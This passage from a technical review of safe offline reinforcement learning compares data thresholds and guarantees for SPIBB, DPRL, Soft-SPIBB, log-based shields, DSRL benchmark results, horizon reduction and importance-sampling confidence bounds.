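This threshold grows linearly with the number of states because of the 2^S inside the logarithm. In *More for Less*, Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023) reduce the growth to logarithmic without changing the algorithm. Their proof replaces an action that has many possible next states with a chain of yes-or-no steps. The first step determines whether the action led to state 1; if not, the second determines whether it led to state 2, and so on. Each step has two outcomes, so 2^S becomes 2². The chains add states, which raises the number of state-action pairs in the union bound to at most S²A², and the logarithm becomes log(8·S²·A²/δ). The new threshold is lower whenever 2^S is greater than 4·S·A, which with four actions means seven or more states.

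A second version also replaces the general L1 inequality with an interval from the beta distribution, which describes the uncertainty about a yes-or-no probability more exactly. The threshold then has no closed-form formula, but a computer can find it by trying different values.

Wienhöft and colleagues work through an example with four actions, γ = 0.95, δ = 0.1, V = 1 and ζ = 0.1. Their formulas give roughly these thresholds:

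| Version | 100 states | 1,000 states |
|---|---|---|
| Original SPIBB | 100 million | 900 million |
| Yes-or-no steps | 21 million | 27 million |
| Yes-or-no steps with beta intervals | 16 million | 22 million |

Even with 100 states, a state-action pair needs more than 10 million visits before SPIBB may change how often the policy takes that action in that state, which Wienhöft and colleagues call infeasible in practice. At one visit per second, 16 million visits to a single pair take about six months. Tightening the logarithmic term can't solve this, because that term is multiplied by 1.28 million, the product of the constant 32, the squared effective horizon (400) and the squared accuracy term (100).

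### Comparing recorded returns directly

Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, avoid most of the constant by comparing recorded returns instead of bounding the errors of two policies in a model. For each state, their method, DPRL, averages the discounted reward that followed in all runs through that state, then computes the same average for only the runs that took action a there. Action a becomes a candidate if it was taken there at least N∧ times and its average is no lower than the state's. DPRL plans using only candidate actions and follows the old controller in states that have none.

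With probability at least 1−δ, the new policy loses at most

(V/(1−γ)) · √( log(C/δ) / N∧ ),

where C is the number of pairs with at least N∧ visits. In the example with 100 states, C is at most 400, and the threshold is about 330,000 visits. That is roughly a fiftieth of the best figure in the table. If only 20 pairs reach the threshold, it falls to about 210,000. (C depends on the log, whereas a strict union bound needs a set of pairs fixed in advance. Using all S·A pairs instead would cost little, because the number is inside a logarithm.)

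The proof uses one return per run for each state, so the visits to a state must come from different runs. DPRL also judges each candidate action on the assumption that the old controller takes over again afterwards, so it misses changes that help only when combined with later changes. If the old controller always turned back after entering the upper row of the icy grid, DPRL would not find the detour.

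DPRL doesn't need to know the baseline's action probabilities, which a hospital, for example, can't specify for its doctors. Sharma and colleagues found that SPIBB's worst results on a 10×10 grid deteriorated when it had to estimate these probabilities from the log. On intensive-care records, DPRL with a threshold of 50 left more than 95% of decisions to the doctors.

Prior knowledge can also increase the counts. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) assumes that the user knows which pairs share the same transition probabilities, but not their values. If ten patches of ice are equally slippery, 20 crossings of each count as 200 records for all of them. Before looking at the data, the method also removes actions that no optimal policy would use, whatever the probabilities are. The paper reports that these techniques make SPIBB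 several orders of magnitude more data-efficient. The guarantee then depends on the assumed structure, because pooling hides the difference if one patch is more slippery than the others.

### Soft-SPIBB

With a threshold of 100, SPIBB treats a pair with 99 visits like one that has never occurred, and a pair with 100 visits like one with a million. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace the threshold with an error budget ε for each state. The new policy has to satisfy

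Σ_a e(s,a) · |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ ε,

where e(s,a) is an error bound that shrinks with the square root of the number of visits.

For example, in a problem with 50 states, four actions and δ = 0.1, one of their error functions gives e = 1.29 for a state-action pair with 10 visits and 0.13 for one with 1,000. With ε = 0.1, the policy can move up to 39 percentage points of probability between two actions with 1,000 visits each, but only 7 points from one of them to an action with 10 visits.

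Their first theorem limits the loss to εV/(1−γ), but it applies only if, in every state of the empirical model, following the new policy for one step and the baseline afterwards is at least as good as following the baseline throughout. DPRL has a similar restriction. A second theorem drops this condition, but its bound grows with the cube of the effective horizon. It also assumes that uncertainty hardly increases from one step to the next under the baseline. A common action that leads to many different states breaks this assumption, because each of those states is visited far less often than the action is taken. Wienhöft and colleagues, citing a study by Scholl and colleagues, note that the assumption rarely holds.

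### How small thresholds perform

None of the SPIBB experiments uses a threshold anywhere near the theoretical one. Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on a 5×5 grid where a move goes in the intended direction three times in four, the baseline earns 0.4 and the best policy earns 0.6. They generated 100,000 datasets for each setting and measured average performance and the average over the worst 1% of datasets.

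Ordinary planning in the empirical model improved on the baseline on average, but its worst 1% of results were far below the baseline, sometimes even with very large datasets. The planner relied on one or two lucky records of actions that the baseline had rarely tried. SPIBB's worst 1% stayed at or above the baseline except with low thresholds and only 10 runs of data, when it fell slightly below. With a threshold of 20, SPIBB was safe and still came close to the optimum on large datasets. When a random controller collected the data, SPIBB was not completely safe at thresholds up to 10 with 20 or fewer runs.

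The strength of the baseline also matters. On randomly generated problems with 50 states, ordinary planning was safe and did better than SPIBB when the baseline was poor, because almost any change was an improvement. When the baseline was close to optimal, only the SPIBB methods had acceptable results in the worst 1%, and even they could lose some reward.

On the same kind of problem, Nadjahi and colleagues found that a fast approximate version of Soft-SPIBB beat SPIBB on average and in the worst 1% of datasets. In the worst 0.1%, it did slightly worse than the baseline only when the baseline was among the strongest and the dataset had fewer than 20 runs.

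Wienhöft and colleagues tested their lower thresholds on three problems, with 1,000 repetitions for each dataset size. They chose a practical threshold for SPIBB, computed the ζ it implies, and used their own bounds to find smaller thresholds that give the same ζ. On the 5×5 grid, the version with beta intervals began to improve on the baseline with about half as much data as standard SPIBB.

Laroche and colleagues also combined SPIBB with a neural network for a simulated helicopter, whose positions and speeds are continuous. They replaced visit counts with a measure that also partially counts visits to nearby states. With thresholds of 8 or more, the learned policy beat the baseline even in the worst 10% of 300 training runs, whereas the same network without SPIBB got the lowest possible score in its worst 10%.

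### A shield computed from the log

SPIBB can't make an unsafe baseline safe, because it copies the baseline wherever data are scarce. Galesloot and colleagues add a shield, a filter that removes dangerous actions before the planner chooses. Earlier shields required a model of everything relevant to safety. Theirs estimates the transition probabilities from the log, but the user has to supply three things:

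- a list of unsafe states and a list of target states
- the transition graph, which shows the possible next states for every action but not their probabilities
- a risk threshold θ that at least one action in every state can meet.

The method first puts an interval around each transition probability. It divides the total failure probability δ by the number of possible transitions to get δ_T. For a pair with n visits, Hoeffding's inequality then gives a half-width of

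√( log(2/δ_T) / (2n) ).

An 8×8 Frozen Lake with four actions and three possible outcomes per action has 768 transitions. With δ = 0.1, the half-widths are:

| Visits to the pair | Half-width |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.27 |
| 7 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 0.022 |

With three visits, the interval runs from 0 to 1 and contains no information. (The intervals are centred on a blend of the observed frequency and a prior guess, while Hoeffding's inequality covers only the observed frequency, so the stated confidence is not exact.)

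The second step computes the worst-case chance of failure for each action. Target states get a success probability of 1 and unsafe states 0. For every other state-action pair, the method averages the success probabilities of the next states, weighted by the least favourable transition probabilities the intervals allow. A state's success probability is that of its best action. Repeating this calculation until the values stop changing gives the worst-case chance of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state.

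Finally, the shield removes every action whose worst-case chance of failure is θ or more. It also removes these actions from the baseline and divides their probability equally among the remaining actions. SPIBB then runs as usual, with the shielded baseline replacing the original as the policy to improve on.

On the icy grid, take θ = 0.2 and δ_T = 0.01. After 20 crossings with one fall, the upper limit on the chance of a fall is 0.41, so the shield removes the direct route. After 200 crossings with 20 falls, the limit is 0.215, still slightly above θ. After 2,000 crossings with 200 falls, it is 0.136, and the shield allows the crossing. The detour needs no data because each of its moves has only one possible outcome in the transition graph, which the user supplies.

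### What the shield guarantees

With probability at least 1−δ, every action the shield allows has a true chance of failure of at most θ, provided the policy takes the safest available actions from then on. To keep the calculation manageable, Galesloot and colleagues leave out the risk that the policy has already taken, so its total risk can exceed θ.

Suppose a path crosses five patches of ice, each with a 10% chance of a fall, and there is a safe way to the target after each patch. With θ = 0.2 and enough data, the shield allows every crossing because the robot could take the safe way afterwards. But a policy that crosses all five falls in 41% of runs, so the shield doesn't enforce a CMDP cost budget. Even the single crossing on the icy grid, which the shield allows after 2,000 records, has an expected cost of 0.09, above the budget of 0.06.

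The guarantee also needs a threshold θ that at least one action in each state can meet. If no action in a state meets it, the method allows the one that comes closest and any others within a small tolerance of it. The robot can then keep moving, but the theorem does not cover its choice in that state.

### The shielding experiments

Galesloot and colleagues tested the shield in four simulated environments with γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.1. They combined it with SPIBB and with DUIPI, an older method that lowers an action's estimated value according to the variance of the estimate. The baselines mixed random actions with a simple rule or a good policy, and the learners had to estimate these baselines from the log.

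| Environment | Task | States | Visit threshold | θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs | reach a goal, avoid five traps | 50 | 3 | 0.2 |
| Wet Chicken | keep a boat close to a waterfall without going over | 26 | 7 | 0.2 |
| Frozen Lake | cross an 8×8 grid with holes | 64 | 3 | 0.2 |
| Pacman | cross a 7×7 maze with two randomly moving ghosts | 117,649 | 3 | 0.01 |

For each dataset size, they repeated the procedure 1,000 times, from collecting the data to measuring the new policy's true performance. They reported the mean performance over all repetitions and over the worst 10 (the worst 1%).

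With small datasets, the shielded methods generally did better than the unshielded ones on both measures, and the gain was larger in the worst 1%. With large datasets, the two converged to similar results, but the shielded methods usually needed less data to reach them. The difference was greatest in Pacman, where even the worst 1% of the shielded results beat the unshielded average at every dataset size.

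In Frozen Lake, the shielded methods almost never produced a policy with a negative average reward. With little data, they avoided the holes but didn't reach the goal, so they earned just above zero, whereas the unshielded methods missed the goal and also took unsafe actions. The shielded methods' average reward stayed above zero at all dataset sizes in three of the four environments. In the fourth, the random problems, it started slightly below zero because many actions carry some risk of a trap.

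Only unsafe states had negative rewards, so a negative total proves that the policy sometimes enters one. An unsafe policy can still earn a positive total, because the boat can collect enough reward near the edge to offset the penalty for going over the waterfall.

More data sometimes made the shielded baseline worse. As the intervals narrow, more actions pass the fixed threshold θ, including risky ones that the shield had removed only because little was known about them. Galesloot and colleagues chose values of θ that worked well with small datasets and kept them for the large ones.

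The gains with small datasets can't come mainly from the intervals. In Frozen Lake, an interval is uninformative until its state-action pair has been visited at least five times. In Pacman, an action that might lead straight to a ghost would need more than 80,000 visits for its interval to satisfy a 1% risk threshold. Much of the early advantage probably comes from the transition graph and the list of unsafe states, which the unshielded methods did not use in this way, and from the rule for infeasible thresholds.

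### Why three visits can be enough, and when they are not

For Frozen Lake with a visit threshold of 3, the improved bound of Wienhöft and colleagues allows a loss of about 257V, although no policy can lose more than 2V. Reducing the allowed loss to 0.1V would take about 20 million visits per state-action pair. Engelen and colleagues cite the habit of setting the threshold by hand as evidence that the methods need too much data. The guarantee for Soft-SPIBB is also too loose. Its main experiments used ε = 2, and its first theorem allows a loss of 40V for that value at γ = 0.95.

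The bound is so large partly because it assumes the largest possible error at every step, as the basic simulation lemma does. In a real log, many of the pairs that the new policy may change have far more visits than the threshold, and their errors partly cancel.

A small threshold also reduces the most common cause of bad policies in these experiments, which is choosing an action that looks good after one or two lucky records. An action that fails half the time has a 50% chance of a perfect record after one trial, 12.5% after three and 0.8% after seven. Excluding actions with fewer than seven records therefore prevents most of these mistakes.

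SPIBB protects much less against rare accidents. An action that causes an accident one time in ten has a 48% chance of causing none in seven trials, and one that does so one time in a hundred has a 93% chance. If the data show no accident, SPIBB may give that action all the probability of the well-visited actions in that state. The benchmarks mostly reward reaching a goal in a small world where mistakes are frequent enough to appear in a few records, so good results there are little evidence of how SPIBB handles accidents that happen once in a hundred or a thousand attempts.

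Choosing the threshold is also hard. In the experiments, researchers could run each learned policy in the simulator and see which thresholds worked. The lowest safe value depended on the size of the log and the policy that collected it. Someone with only a log can't run this check, and the formulas that would replace it require hundreds of thousands of visits even in the best case.

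## Experiments that vary the amount of data

When the formulas require more data than anyone has, researchers can instead find out how much is enough from a learning curve, which plots the true performance of a learned policy against the size of the log. For a clean curve, they have to draw logs of every size from the same source, run each learned policy to measure its true reward and cost, and repeat the procedure many times.

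An experiment must draw a new log for each repetition to measure sampling error. On the icy grid, a planner given the same 20 crossings makes the same choice every time, so repeating the run doesn't show how often other logs of 20 crossings would lead to a bad choice. The main experiments on SPIBB and on shielding drew at least 1,000 logs per setting, which is feasible for small problems. Training neural networks takes much longer, and the neural safety studies below use only three to five training runs per setting.

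### The DSRL benchmark

Researchers usually test neural methods on DSRL, a benchmark of 38 simulated tasks by Liu and colleagues. Of these, 21 come from SafetyGymnasium, where robots move around hazards or keep to a speed limit, eight are similar but shorter tasks from BulletSafetyGym, and nine are driving tasks from MetaDrive. Each task has a dataset of 651 to 5,728 runs. To collect the runs, Liu and colleagues trained several safe learning algorithms under different cost limits, pooled the results, and removed some of the runs that had nearly the same total reward and cost.

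The protocol trains each method three times under each of three cost limits, such as 10, 20 and 40, and runs every learned policy for 20 episodes. It divides the cost by the limit, so a value of 1 means the cost equals the limit, and averages the results over all limits, training runs and episodes. It also scales rewards to run from about 0 to 1, where 0 and 1 correspond to the lowest and highest rewards in the data for that task.

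| Method | SafetyGymnasium: reward / cost | BulletSafetyGym: reward / cost | MetaDrive: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating all runs | 0.46 / 3.03 | 0.64 / 3.36 | 0.42 / 2.06 |
| Imitating only runs within the limit | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.58 |
| CDT | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.50 / 3.29 | 0.74 / 3.11 | 0.54 / 2.05 |
| BEAR-Lag | 0.39 / 2.70 | 0.48 / 3.80 | 0.02 / 0.39 |
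| CPQ | 0.27 / 2.79 | 0.33 / 1.12 | −0.06 / 0.06 |
| COptiDICE | 0.37 / 2.65 | 0.55 / 2.55 | 0.58 / 2.77 |

Only imitation of the safe runs stays within the limit on average in all three groups. CDT, a sequence model that takes a target reward and a target cost as inputs, comes close. BCQ-Lag, BEAR-Lag and CPQ estimate future costs with value functions, and their policies range from exceeding the limit several times over to hardly moving. Liu and colleagues attribute this to errors in the estimated cost, which make the penalty too weak or too strong.

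The protocol has two weaknesses as a test of transfer error. First, averaging over limits can hide violations. A policy with a cost of 15 under all three limits scores 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375, which average to 0.875, so it counts as safe even though it exceeds the strictest limit by 50%. Second, the three training runs share one dataset, so the spread between them reflects randomness in training and evaluation, not sampling error in the dataset.

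### An upper estimate of cost

COptiDICE, which learns density ratios and then extracts a policy by weighted imitation, guards against sampling error by using a pessimistic cost estimate. This estimate is the highest cost under any reweighting of the log within a set Kullback–Leibler divergence ε of the original. For example, the icy-grid log with one fall in 20 crossings underestimates the true fall rate. With ε = 0.02, the worst reweighting raises the estimated rate from 0.05 to about 0.10, the true rate, and the direct route no longer appears to be within the cost limit.

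Lee and colleagues tested their COptiDICE algorithm on randomly generated CMDPs small enough to evaluate policies exactly. They varied the number of logged runs and used behaviour policies that either met the cost limit or broke it. When runs were few, policies learned with the plain cost estimate broke the limit. Using the upper cost estimate controlled cost much better with the same data.

The upper estimate was not enough on DSRL, where COptiDICE's average cost was more than two and a half times the limit in every group. Neural networks add errors that don't depend on the number of records, and ε accounts for them only by chance. Reweighting can give a logged fall more weight, but it can't add a fall that isn't in the log. If none of the 20 crossings ended in a fall, the upper estimate of the cost is zero for any ε.

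### More runs from the same mixture

Liu and colleagues also trained the DSRL methods on different percentages of the runs. For most methods, cost fell as the dataset grew. BCQ-Lag and CPQ depended noticeably on the amount of data, while CDT did well even with sparse data. These results probably understate the effect of less data, because the density filter that shrinks the datasets is designed to preserve variety. A real log that is ten times shorter also loses rare events.

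In *FOSP*, Cao, Xin and colleagues (2024) ran a cleaner test on one SafetyGymnasium task, in which a robot has to reach a series of goals without touching hazards or vases. The robot sees only 64×64-pixel camera images. FOSP first trains a world model, a neural network that predicts the next observation, reward and cost, and then trains a policy largely on runs that the model generates. The standard dataset has 600 runs, 200 each from a safe, an unsafe and a random policy. Cao and colleagues also used versions with 300 and 900 runs in the same proportions.

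Larger datasets led to better and safer policies, but the improvement shrank as the data grew. Three dataset sizes are too few to determine how quickly the error falls with the number of runs, n. An error proportional to 1/√n would fall by 29% from 300 to 600 runs and by 18% from 600 to 900. An error proportional to 1/n would also give shrinking gains (50%, then 33%), and so would a curve about to level off.

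After offline training on the standard dataset, the policy still had plenty of room to improve. Its average cost was 7.5 per episode and its reward was 8.1. Half a million steps of further training in the environment reduced the cost to 0.23 and raised the reward to 13.5.

### The same amount of data with different contents

Cao and colleagues next kept the total at 600 runs and changed the ratio of safe to unsafe ones. Training only on safe runs produced a policy with high reward and high cost, while training only on unsafe runs produced a conservative policy with low reward and low cost.

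This reversal comes from the world model. If every run in the dataset has zero cost, the model learns to predict zero cost everywhere, including inside hazards, and the policy drives through them. If every run is unsafe, the model generates so many dangerous situations that the policy stops pursuing the goal. Mixing in random runs lowered the cost of policies trained on safe data and raised the reward of those trained on unsafe data.

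In an experiment on DSRL, Liu and colleagues made two datasets, both smaller than the original. For the first, they discarded high-reward runs from the low-cost half of the data, so the remaining high-reward runs all had high costs. For the second, they discarded high-reward runs from the high-cost half. On the BulletSafetyGym tasks, training on the first dataset usually led to high costs and high rewards, while training on the second tended to reduce costs. If an experiment doesn't control which runs are removed as the dataset shrinks, its learning curve could therefore rise or fall.

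### Logs without violations

Operators of dangerous equipment try to avoid accidents while collecting data. When a robot arm is about to hit something, a supervisor stops it, so the log ends in a state that is still safe but from which the arm could not have avoided a collision on its own. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied such logs in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*. They removed the unsafe records from datasets for 17 SafetyGymnasium tasks, except for 100 per task that they kept for a separate purpose. The methods had to avoid violations altogether, but the evaluation counted a policy as safe if its average cost was at most 10 per episode, which corresponds to 1 in this table.

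| Method | Average reward | Average cost | Tasks with a safe policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 0.36 | 4.44 | 0 of 17 |
| LSPC | 0.38 | 6.99 | 2 of 17 |
| LSPC with PROCO | 0.19 | 1.44 | 8 of 17 |
| CAPS | 0.38 | 4.96 | 1 of 17 |
| CAPS with PROCO | 0.11 | 0.69 | 12 of 17 |
| FISOR | 0.50 | 10.70 | 0 of 17 |
| FISOR with PROCO | 0.14 | 0.60 | 15 of 17 |

FISOR is designed to prevent all violations, and Xue and colleagues note that it does well when the data contain many unsafe examples. Without them, it had the highest cost in this table. Even a policy trained simply to imitate only safe records was unsafe on every task, because a policy that copies the approach to an obstacle has no supervisor to stop it.

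PROCO compensates for the accidents missing from the log by using a language model to write a cost function from a description of the safety rule. The function is designed to mark states close to a violation as unsafe too. PROCO uses the 100 retained records to check that the function identifies real violations. A dynamics model trained on the log then simulates a few steps from logged states, and PROCO uses the simulated runs that end in a violation in place of the missing accidents when it estimates costs.

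Safety improved, but reward fell by half or more for all three methods. Leaving out the dynamics model made the policies much less safe, as did using longer simulated runs in the navigation tasks, where the dynamics model was less accurate.

### Do unsafe examples matter more than the total?

Results from logs without violations suggest that unsafe examples are more useful than their number alone would indicate, but a log can lack such examples for two different reasons.

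The records in FOSP's safe-only dataset are accurate, but they don't cover the hazards because the behaviour policy avoided them. A pessimistic method based on counts would treat the hazards as unknown and stay away. FOSP's world model instead filled the gap with zeros.

Deleting the accidents from a log is worse than having less data, because it biases the remaining records. Suppose a robot crosses ice 1,000 times and falls 100 times, and someone deletes the falls, leaving 900 safe crossings. A standard 95% upper limit on the fall rate is then 0.33%, when the true rate is 10%. With ten times as many crossings, the limit would drop to 0.033%, so more data would make the wrong answer look more certain. A log of twenty crossings with the falls left in would be a better basis for a decision. The theoretical guarantees don't apply to the filtered log, because its next states no longer follow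 the true transition probabilities.

*OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) comes closest to separating the two quantities. Its method learns from a small set of undesirable runs, all with high reward and high cost, and a larger mixed set of high-reward runs whose costs vary. Neither set has reward or cost labels. OSIL trains a cost model to score the undesirable runs above the mixed ones, then imitates the mixed set while penalising actions with a high predicted cost.

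Burnwal and colleagues varied the amount of data for a task in which a robot has to circle close to a boundary without crossing it. They first reduced the undesirable examples from 50 to 20, 10 and 5, keeping the mixed set at 673 runs. They then kept all 50 undesirable examples and cut the mixed set to 500, 200 and 100 runs. Performance gradually worsened in both experiments. Each result is the average of five training runs.

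The number of undesirable examples and the size of the mixed set therefore both matter, at least on this task. The undesirable examples show what to avoid, while the mixed set shows how to do the task and helps the cost model tell costly behaviour from ordinary behaviour. Performance on this task improved when Burnwal and colleagues replaced the learned cost model with the true costs, so 50 examples had not been enough to identify the costs fully. The mixed set also contains many costly runs (its average cost is 130, compared with 248 for the undesirable examples), so shrinking it removes unsafe behaviour from the data too.

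Adding unsafe data can also make the learned policy less safe. When Xue and colleagues put back 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the unsafe records, the cost of the policies learned with PROCO increased moderately with the share restored. They suspect this is because the imitation part of the training also copies unsafe actions. PROCO's safety advantage over FISOR was largest when unsafe records were scarce. With all of them restored, PROCO was still safer but earned somewhat less reward.

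Together, these results suggest that the first few unsafe examples are more useful than the same number of additional safe ones, provided that the method uses the unsafe ones to estimate costs rather than imitating them. FOSP's test replaced one kind of run with the other, and OSIL's changed one set at a time. Measuring the difference would require varying the numbers of safe and unsafe runs independently over a grid of sizes, on more than one task.

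### From one million to one billion transitions

The datasets in these safety studies have at most a few million transitions. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, went up to a billion, though only for reward. They chose four difficult simulated tasks in which a robot has to reach a specified goal:

- moving several cubes to target positions with a robot arm
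- solving a light-switching puzzle on a 4×5 grid of buttons
- solving the same kind of puzzle on a 4×6 grid
- steering a humanoid body through a giant maze.

Park and colleagues trained four standard methods on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion transitions, with four training runs per setting. Scripted controllers generated the data by moving random cubes, pressing random buttons or walking to random places. Flow BC only imitates the data, while the other three methods, IQL, CRL and SAC+BC, also learn a value function.

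None of the four methods solved all four tasks, even with a billion transitions. On the cube task, all of them failed completely. On the other three tasks, success rates often levelled off far below 100%.

Park and colleagues removed several possible explanations in advance by giving the methods exact positions instead of images and leaving out test goals that would require generalising beyond the data. The same methods solved versions with fewer objects using data from the same scripts, which suggests that the scripts cover the necessary behaviour. Making the networks up to 35 times larger, to 591 million parameters, improved performance on some tasks but was not enough to master them. Nine further variations, including different architectures, learning rates and batch sizes, brought no general improvement.

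### How errors accumulate over the horizon

Park and colleagues attribute the plateaus to the length of the tasks. Many value-based methods learn by temporal-difference updates, which set the estimated value of a state-action pair to the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next state. Any error in the next state's estimate passes into the current estimate, and then into the estimate for each earlier state, back to the start of the task.

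A simulated combination lock makes it possible to observe this directly. The lock has H states in a row and two actions per state. One action moves the agent forward, and the other sends it back to the beginning. Every step has a cost of 1 until the agent reaches the end. The dataset covers all states evenly, so coverage isn't a problem, and the correct values are known exactly.

They compared ordinary one-step updates with 64-step updates, which add up 64 logged rewards before relying on an estimate of the remaining reward. As the lock's length H increased from 256 to 4,096, performance fell faster with one-step updates. Both versions had similar errors relative to their own update targets, but the one-step version had much larger errors relative to the correct values, and these errors grew with distance from the end of the lock.

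If every update adds an error of 0.01 in the same direction, a chain of 4,096 one-step updates is off by about 41 at the start. With 64-step updates, the chain has only 64 links and is off by 0.64. More data doesn't shorten the chain. In the experiment, larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target updates made little or no difference, while the 64-step version did much better with the default network.

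A second difficulty is that, even with perfect values, the policy network has to learn which immediate action serves a distant goal, and in a maze the right action depends on the whole layout. A hierarchical policy uses one network to propose a subgoal a short way ahead and another to choose actions to reach it.

On the four large tasks, multi-step updates often improved both the slope and the final level of the learning curve. Hierarchical policies helped on a different set of tasks, and some methods had no success on the cube task without them. Park and colleagues combined the two in a method called SHARSA. It samples several subgoals from a network that imitates the data, picks the one with the highest estimated value, and imitates the logged actions that lead there. SHARSA, including a variant that also selects actions by value, was the only method with substantial success on all four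 tasks.

It still did not reach 100% on all of them with a billion transitions, and its performance did not always rise steadily with the amount of data. Multi-step updates also have a drawback, because they rely on the logged behaviour being close to optimal over short stretches. If a learner used them to estimate safety costs, each estimate would include 64 steps of the old controller's behaviour, however safe the new policy is.

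### Where the curves depart from the square-root rate

Under the square-root rate, going from 1 million to 1 billion transitions should divide the error by about 32. Success rates don't show errors directly, however. Suppose a task requires 100 correct decisions in a row, and the chance of a wrong decision is 10% with 1 million transitions and falls at the square-root rate. The success rate would then be:

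| Transitions | Chance of a wrong decision | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10% | 0.003% |
| 10 million | 3.2% | 4% |
| 100 million | 1% | 37% |
| 1 billion | 0.32% | 73% |

A curve that stays at zero, like those on the cube task, could therefore still be consistent with a steadily falling error that is too large to allow any success. A curve that rises and then levels off halfway is harder to reconcile with this rate. It suggests an error of the form

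a/√m + B,

where m is the number of transitions and B is a floor that data can't lower. If the first term is 1 at 1 million transitions and B is 0.3, the total error falls from 1.3 to 0.62, 0.40 and 0.33. The last 900 million transitions then remove only 0.07.

The theory for large state spaces already allows for such a floor. Le and colleagues' bound, for example, includes a term that more records don't reduce. The usual 1/ε² guarantees remove the floor by assuming suitable function classes and exact optimisation, but networks trained for a fixed number of steps aren't guaranteed to meet either assumption. Park and colleagues used 5 million training steps for every dataset size in their main comparison, so their curves show what more data achieves with limited computation. Much longer training might lower some of the plateaus.

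This also explains why shortening the horizon helped where more data did not. In theory, a longer horizon requires more records, but enough records always make up for it. But if each update adds a small error that more records cannot remove, a longer horizon multiplies that error.

It is less certain whether cost estimates level off in the same way, because the billion-transition experiment had no safety constraint. One hint comes from the circle tasks in DSRL. Liu and colleagues point out that these tasks have almost identical definitions in SafetyGymnasium and BulletSafetyGym, but the SafetyGymnasium versions have longer horizons and shorter simulation steps. The car robot's datasets are similar in size, with 1,271 runs of up to 500 steps in SafetyGymnasium and 1,450 runs of up to 300 steps in BulletSafetyGym. All seven methods had a higher cost relative to the limit on the longer task,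 with CDT rising from 0.95 to 1.73 and CPQ from 0.33 to 2.29. The simulators and cost limits also differ, so the horizon may not be the only reason.

A floor would be more serious for cost than for reward, because the safety margin must cover it too. The reward guarantee derived from transition counts requires the slack to be at least twice the margin, so if the floor alone is more than half the slack, that guarantee fails no matter how large the log is.

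## Real logs and statistical certificates

The learning curves so far came from simulators, where researchers could run each learned policy and measure its true reward and cost. A hospital or warehouse has to judge a new policy before running it, so it must estimate the policy's reward and cost from logged data alone, the same kind of data that trained the policy. Researchers call this off-policy evaluation.

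Training and evaluating a policy on the same log can produce the same error in both steps. If the log happens to contain few falls on the ice, the learner favours the direct route, and the evaluation also makes that route look safe. Using separate records for the two steps removes this problem, but the estimate can still be far off if the old controller rarely did what the new policy would do.

### Importance weights over several steps

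Fitted Q evaluation, which Le and colleagues used for cost, estimates a value function for the new policy from the logged transitions. Its accuracy depends on the function class. Importance sampling needs neither a value function nor a model of the environment. It reweights the logged runs so that, on average, they resemble runs of the new policy π. The weight of a run is the product, over all its steps, of

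π(a|s) / π_b(a|s),

where π_b is the behaviour policy. The transition probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel. Multiplying each run's cost by its weight and averaging gives an unbiased estimate of the new policy's cost, provided that the old policy sometimes takes every action the new one might take.

Suppose a robot repeatedly chooses between two actions. The old controller picks each with probability 0.5, and the new policy picks the first with probability 0.9. The ratio is 1.8 for the first action and 0.2 for the second. A run with the first action, then the second, then the first again has a weight of 1.8 × 0.2 × 1.8 = 0.648.

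To see how the error grows, suppose also that every run has a cost of exactly 1, so the correct answer is 1. The estimate is then the average weight. The expected squared ratio is 0.9²/0.5 + 0.1²/0.5 = 1.64 per decision, so the variance of the weight after T decisions is 1.64^T − 1.

| Decisions per run | Largest weight | Standard error with 1,000 runs | Runs for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
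| 1 | 1.8 | 0.03 | 64 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 0.06 | 340 |
| 5 | 19 | 0.10 | 1,100 |
| 10 | 357 | 0.37 | 14,000 |
| 20 | 127,000 | 4.5 | 2 million |

With ten decisions, runs that contain only the first action supply 35% of the total weight on average. Only one run in 1,024 is like this, so a log of 1,000 runs has a 38% chance of containing none. Any confidence bound has to allow for these missing runs, so it widens quickly as the horizon grows. More data narrows it only in proportion to the square root of the number of runs.

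Decisions on which the two policies agree have a ratio of 1, so they don't add error. If the new policy picked the first action with probability 0.6 instead of 0.9, the standard error after 20 decisions would fall from 4.5 to 0.03. Importance sampling therefore works best for small changes to the old policy. Laroche and colleagues note that it can handle infinitely many states, but has high variance and fails on long tasks.

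Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs, which reduces variance but introduces bias. Doubly robust estimators start from a fitted value function and use importance weights to correct its errors.

### High-confidence policy improvement

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, turned importance-sampling estimates into a lower confidence bound on a new policy's expected return. Their companion paper, *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), uses such bounds to decide whether to release a policy. The user chooses a performance floor and a failure probability δ, and the method returns a policy below the floor with probability at most δ. A version with a cost budget works like this:

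1. Split the logged runs into a training set and a test set.
2. Use the training set to find a candidate policy.
3. Use importance sampling on the test set to compute a lower bound on the candidate's reward and an upper bound on its cost.
4. Return the candidate if both bounds are acceptable. Otherwise, report "no solution found".

A larger test set gives a tighter bound but leaves less data for learning. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) describes a way to use one set of runs to predict the bound that a given number of runs would produce, which helps a learner avoid candidates that would probably fail. It also stresses that "safe" here describes a belief about the policy given the data, not a property of the policy itself.

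The failure probability δ applies to a single test. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the bound for a version of the method that improves the policy repeatedly. Over k rounds, the failure probability can be as high as kδ, not 2δ as the original paper stated. With δ = 0.05, the bound reaches 1 after 20 rounds and no longer guarantees anything.

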